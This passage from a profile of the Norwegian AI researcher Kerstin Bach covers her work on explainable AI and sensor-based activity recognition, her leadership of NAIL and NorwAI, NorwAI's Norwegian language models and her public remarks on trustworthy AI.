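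Their PerCE method (2025) does this for multivariate time series, which are several measurements recorded over time, such as signals from different sensors. These are harder to explain than a short list of attributes because changing a single reading may have no effect, and changing many at once can produce a signal that no real person would generate. PerCE makes its changes hierarchically. Bayrak and Bach also published CEval, a toolkit for evaluating counterfactuals, in 2024.

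A counterfactual describes how the model behaves, and the patient may respond differently. In the invented example, sleeping longer would change the prediction, but it might not speed up recovery if pain causes both the poor sleep and the slow recovery. A 2026 review in *Machine Learning* by Anna Rodum Bjøru, Helge Langseth, Inga Strümke and Bach categorises causal methods for explaining a model after training.

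### Recognising activity from sensors

People often misjudge how much they move, which is a problem for research on back pain and for any app that gives advice on activity. In 2021 Aleksej Logacjov, Bach, Mork and two colleagues published HARTH, a dataset for training models to recognise human activities from body-worn accelerometers. These sensors record movement as a series of numbers, and a model has to learn which patterns correspond to activities such as walking or sitting.

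Labelling the activities in the training recordings by hand takes a lot of time, so Logacjov and Bach also developed self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled recordings. In one of them, the researchers hide parts of the sensor signals and train the model to reconstruct them. The model can then learn to recognise the activities from fewer labelled examples.

Bach and her colleagues in health research have used sensor data from HUNT, a large Norwegian population health study. In a 2023 paper, they used data from 23,993 adults to test whether a statistical model could correct people's estimates of how long they sit. In 2025 Rayane Haddadj, Anne Lovise Nordstoga and colleagues, including Bach, published a study in *JAMA Network Open* on how the amount and intensity of walking relate to the risk of chronic low back pain.

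## What does she lead, and what has she said publicly about AI?

According to her NTNU staff profile as of November 2026, Bach directs the Norwegian Open AI Lab (NAIL) and is research director of the Norwegian Research Center for AI Innovation (NorwAI). Both are based at the university's Department of Computer Science. In public she has mostly argued that AI should be trustworthy and serve human needs. She has said little about regulation and does not discuss the risks of more advanced AI in her interviews or articles.

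### From associate professor to research director

In 2020 the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) listed Bach as an associate professor at NTNU. She was a full professor by 6 October 2023, when NorwAI (2023) announced her as its new research director, replacing Kjetil Nørvåg, who was leaving for a sabbatical.

A year later Bach took a sabbatical herself. Terje Brasethvik, who had a doctorate in information systems from NTNU and ten years' experience at the consultancy Bouvet, stood in for her from autumn 2024. NorwAI expected her back in autumn 2025. By January 2026 NorwAI again listed her as research director, with Brasethvik as a member of the core team. In July 2026, *Spotlight on Kerstin Bach*, a short profile by ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, gave her the same title.

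Her other two posts are less well documented. Her NTNU profile lists her as deputy head of the department's Data and Artificial Intelligence unit, a position she already held in October 2023. The unit's page, *Data and artificial intelligence*, lists Dhruv Gupta as head but no deputy. She may well still be deputy head, but the profile is not always up to date. For example, it lists SupportPrim as a current project even though it gives 2024 as the year the project ended.

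It is harder to tell when she became director of NAIL. In October 2023, NorwAI described her only as part of the lab. When the bank SpareBank 1 SMN launched a partnership with the lab in 2024, NTNU named Heri Ramampiaro, the head of department, as its director. The lab's *People* page from January 2026 lists no director and omits Bach, although she had belonged to the lab for years. She must have taken over between the 2024 launch and November 2026.

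### The Norwegian Open AI Lab

NAIL began as a joint lab of NTNU and the telecoms company Telenor. Telenor, NTNU and the research institute SINTEF announced the initiative in 2016 at Arendalsuka, an annual political festival in southern Norway, according to The Fast Mode's *Telenor invites Norwegian businesses to partner on new Open AI Lab*. The Telenor-NTNU AI-Lab started work on 1 January 2017, and NTNU officially opened it on 8 March with two government ministers among the guests. The founders later invited other Norwegian businesses to join, and the expanded lab took its present name.

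Bach was involved while the lab still had its old name. She was then an associate professor at NTNU, and she introduced the lab with Ruocco, a researcher at Telenor, in a set of slides called *AILab Overview*. They planned to follow an "open lab principle", under which companies and other academic groups could take part and share datasets and research problems, with strict requirements on ethics and privacy. The "Open" in the current name probably comes from this principle.

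Such a lab gives researchers access to real problems and data, which companies rarely publish. The companies meet students and specialists they might work with or hire. According to Telenor's *Top 10 signs that Norway's Open AI Lab has lived up to expectations*, NAIL had 12 partners by the end of 2020, including the bank DNB and the energy company Equinor, and more than 75 PhD students in AI. Telenor helped found the lab and was praising its own project, but by its figures the lab had grown well beyond the original three organisations.

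Much of the cooperation happens through master's theses. Companies and public bodies present topics at a yearly event, and students choose among them. The Norwegian Open AI Lab's *News* page describes one such project from 2019, in which Espen Meidell and Edvard Schreiner Sjøblom worked with Sealab Ocean Group on recognising individual salmon using machine learning. In 2020, Bach wrote a paper on salmon recognition with the two students and two other researchers.

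Under a larger agreement, SpareBank 1 SMN is investing 40 million Norwegian kroner over five years in research on responsible AI and financial crime, and in developing expertise for businesses in Central Norway.

In October 2023 an interviewer asked Bach to explain the difference between NAIL and NorwAI. She called NAIL a hub where researchers meet, start projects, join public debates and work with students and partners. NorwAI, she said, has fixed-term funding until 2028 and works closely with industry on practical problems that the companies bring. Martinkenaite had similarly presented NorwAI at its launch as an applied complement to NAIL, in *New Norwegian AI centre ready to shape the future*. The two overlap a good deal in practice. Telenor, DNB and SpareBank 1 SMN are partners of both, and the centres have held their thesis event together.

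### NorwAI and its partners

NorwAI opened in October 2020. The Research Council of Norway and the partners fund it through a scheme for long-term joint research by companies and academic groups. NTNU's research partners are SINTEF, the Norwegian Computing Center and the universities of Oslo and Stavanger. NorwAI listed twelve industrial partners in January 2026, including the broadcaster NRK, the media company Schibsted, the grid operator Statnett and DNV, which assesses the safety of industrial systems. By April, NorwAI (2026) had added two from healthcare: Hemit, the IT company of Central Norway's health authority, and the start-up Medbric.

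Jon Atle Gulla is the centre's director. Bach, as research director, has reported on its research progress at the annual conference and written about its research forum. The research is divided into work packages with their own leaders, on subjects such as trustworthy AI, streaming data and AI in society. In 2023 Bach expected the centre to educate about 500 master's students and 20 to 40 PhDs over its eight years. NorwAI (2025) gave a later target of 25 PhD candidates and postdoctoral researchers.

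NorwAI is best known for its Norwegian language models, which are mainly the work of Gulla and colleagues such as Jon Espen Ingvaldsen, Lemei Zhang and Peng Liu. On 17 August 2023 the team presented its largest model at the time, NorGPT-23B, at Arendalsuka. That autumn, Bach said the model could become "a national infrastructure in its field".

NorwAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) argues for building such models partly on political grounds, saying that Norway needs control over models built on Norwegian data and values. In the same report, Åse Wetås, director of the Language Council of Norway, makes the more practical argument that specialist terms are rare in Norwegian text, so a model may learn them badly. Professionals who stop trusting it may then switch to English, and Norwegian would be used less in their fields.

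NorwAI released six models in 2024, and by November users had downloaded them more than 10,000 times, according to NorwAI (2024). The downloads show interest in the models, but not whether people found them useful. Brasethvik said at the time that the next step was to get the models into everyday applications. He also said that NorwAI had never meant to compete to build the biggest model. Smaller models need less computing power, and a company can run them on its own machines without sending its data elsewhere.

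In October 2025, Hemit was planning to test whether Norwegian models perform better than large international ones in healthcare. That comparison matters more than the download count, since a hospital has little reason to accept worse answers just because a model was trained in Norway.

Norwegian text is also scarce, and much of the best is under copyright. In December 2023 the Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library to investigate how valuable copyrighted material is for training. The library, NorwAI and a University of Oslo group took this on in a project called Mimir. The library was to prepare one dataset with copyrighted material and one without, and the other two would train models on both and compare them. A fair comparison could inform a payment scheme for authors and publishers, though the researchers left the scheme to the library.

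### Trust, privacy and TrustLLM

NorwAI's stated aim is to speed up "sustainable and trustworthy" AI in Norwegian industry. Some of its work on trust is technical. In the 2023 annual report, Anders Løland of the Norwegian Computing Center describes how researchers there built a public test for software that removes personal information from text. The test contains 1,268 English-language cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which the researchers marked the passages a program should mask. These include indirect clues, such as a birth year, profession and former employer, which together may identify someone without a name.

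Løland's group also worked with legal scholars on what counts as anonymous. They concluded that it is virtually impossible to anonymise text or images fully while the original data still exists. A developer can therefore estimate a language model's privacy risk but cannot rule it out. This complicates the health projects NorwAI wants to pursue, because clinical notes contain many indirect clues to a patient's identity.

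Other researchers study how people and organisations use AI. NorwAI planned to add another professor, Eric Monteiro, and another PhD student to its "AI in Society" work in 2025, after its scientific advisory board recommended more attention to societal effects. In January 2026 the centre held a seminar on technology and democracy with Hemit and the Falstad Center, a memorial and human rights centre. According to NorwAI's *News & Events* page, 22 people took part, from fields including healthcare, finance, the church and labour unions.

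Bach is also involved in TrustLLM, an EU-funded project that runs from 2023 to 2026. Its full title refers to "trustworthy and factual" language-model technology for Europe, and an article in NorwAI's annual report describes it as an answer to hallucinations, the false statements that language models generate as if they were fact. NTNU lists TrustLLM among her current projects but doesn't state her role. It gives more detail on earlier EU projects, listing her, for example, as a task leader in Back-UP, which developed models to predict recovery from neck and low back pain.

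### Service to the field

Bach's work for the research community still centres on case-based reasoning. She co-edited the proceedings of the 2019 International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning and wrote a report on the conference for *The AI Magazine* with Klaus-Dieter Althoff, Ralph Bergmann and Cindy Marling. She also co-wrote a similar report on the 2017 conference. In 2022 she and Stelios Kapetanakis edited the papers of the conference's doctoral consortium, where PhD students present their research plans, and she wrote the preface for the 2023 edition.

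In October 2023 Bach chaired the knowledge-management group of the German Society for Computer Science, a field related to her thesis on knowledge acquisition. NTNU's profile now lists her as a board member of both that group and the Norwegian AI Society. She is also a member of ELLIS and of the professional associations ACM and IEEE. In 2023 she and Bjørnar Tessem gave a two-day Nordic seminar on explainable AI (XAI), the subject of much of her recent research.

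### Her public statements on AI

Bach's clearest comment on current policy comes from the October 2023 interview, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act, a law that sets stricter rules for higher-risk uses of AI. She called NorwAI's language-model programme "extremely timely", and said that with the act coming, the work on trustworthiness and AI's position in society was "both interesting and important". She did not say whether she thought the act itself was a good law.

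The interviewer also told her that some people saw NorwAI as a closed community. "Absolutely not," she answered, and pointed to its publications and public lectures. That is a reasonable answer about the research, but it doesn't address how much of the companies' own data and results outsiders can see.

In April 2026 she wrote an article on NorwAI's spring forum, which she opened by asking how AI research can move "from promising methods to trustworthy solutions in practice". She described an important shift in the field, with researchers now asking whether a system is understandable, robust and fair as well as whether it performs well. She added that success with generative AI depends as much on people, workflows and competence as on the models. She was partly summarising other people's talks, but her own trials also suggest this. Some patients in the second selfBACK trial never opened the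 app, so a better similarity measure would not have helped them.

Three months later ELLIS quoted her on her long-term goal, which is for AI to remain "an attractive and credible research field" with responsible applications centred on human needs. "AI should ultimately improve our lives," she said, and she thinks both scientific progress and public trust depend on keeping to this purpose. Few researchers would disagree, and in the quoted remarks she does not say what she would give up for it, for instance whether she would accept a less accurate model because clinicians could understand it better.

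Her lectures are weaker evidence of her views because, for most of them, only the titles are public. In 2024 she spoke at an ECAI workshop on "Involving Practitioners in Artificial Intelligence Development", and in 2025 she gave a seminar called "XAI for Trustworthy AI". The titles suggest that she thinks practitioners should be involved in development and that explanations can help build trust. Her research supports the first interpretation better, since she has repeatedly built systems with mechanics, physiotherapists and other experts. Her paper on explaining similarity did not test whether the explanations helped.

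Bach said in 2023 that she enjoys being challenged by students' curiosity and their eagerness to "dig even deeper". She also taught AI in a 2022 continuing-education course on technologies for digitalisation.

Bach has shown her support for women in computing through her activities rather than in published arguments. In 2023 she gave an AI workshop at womENcourage, a European conference for women in computing, which NorwAI includes in its *User-oriented dissemination* list. The ELLIS profile of her appeared in a series on its female members.

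Bach does not say in any of these interviews or articles which AI rules she would support or whether she thinks more capable systems could become dangerous. She may have discussed regulation on a 2025 panel called "Governance for Innovation" at an AI policy summit in Delft, or on a June 2026 panel at a language-technology conference in Trondheim, but there is no published account of her remarks at either.

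Some of Bach's colleagues at NorwAI have taken firmer positions, in two articles that she did not sign. In December 2025, Monteiro and the sociologist Emil Røyrvik warned that Norway could lose control of its digital infrastructure by relying on American technology companies. In February 2026, Gulla and Sven Størmer Thaulow, who chairs NorwAI's board, argued that Norway must build its own language models to be able to test whether such models work.
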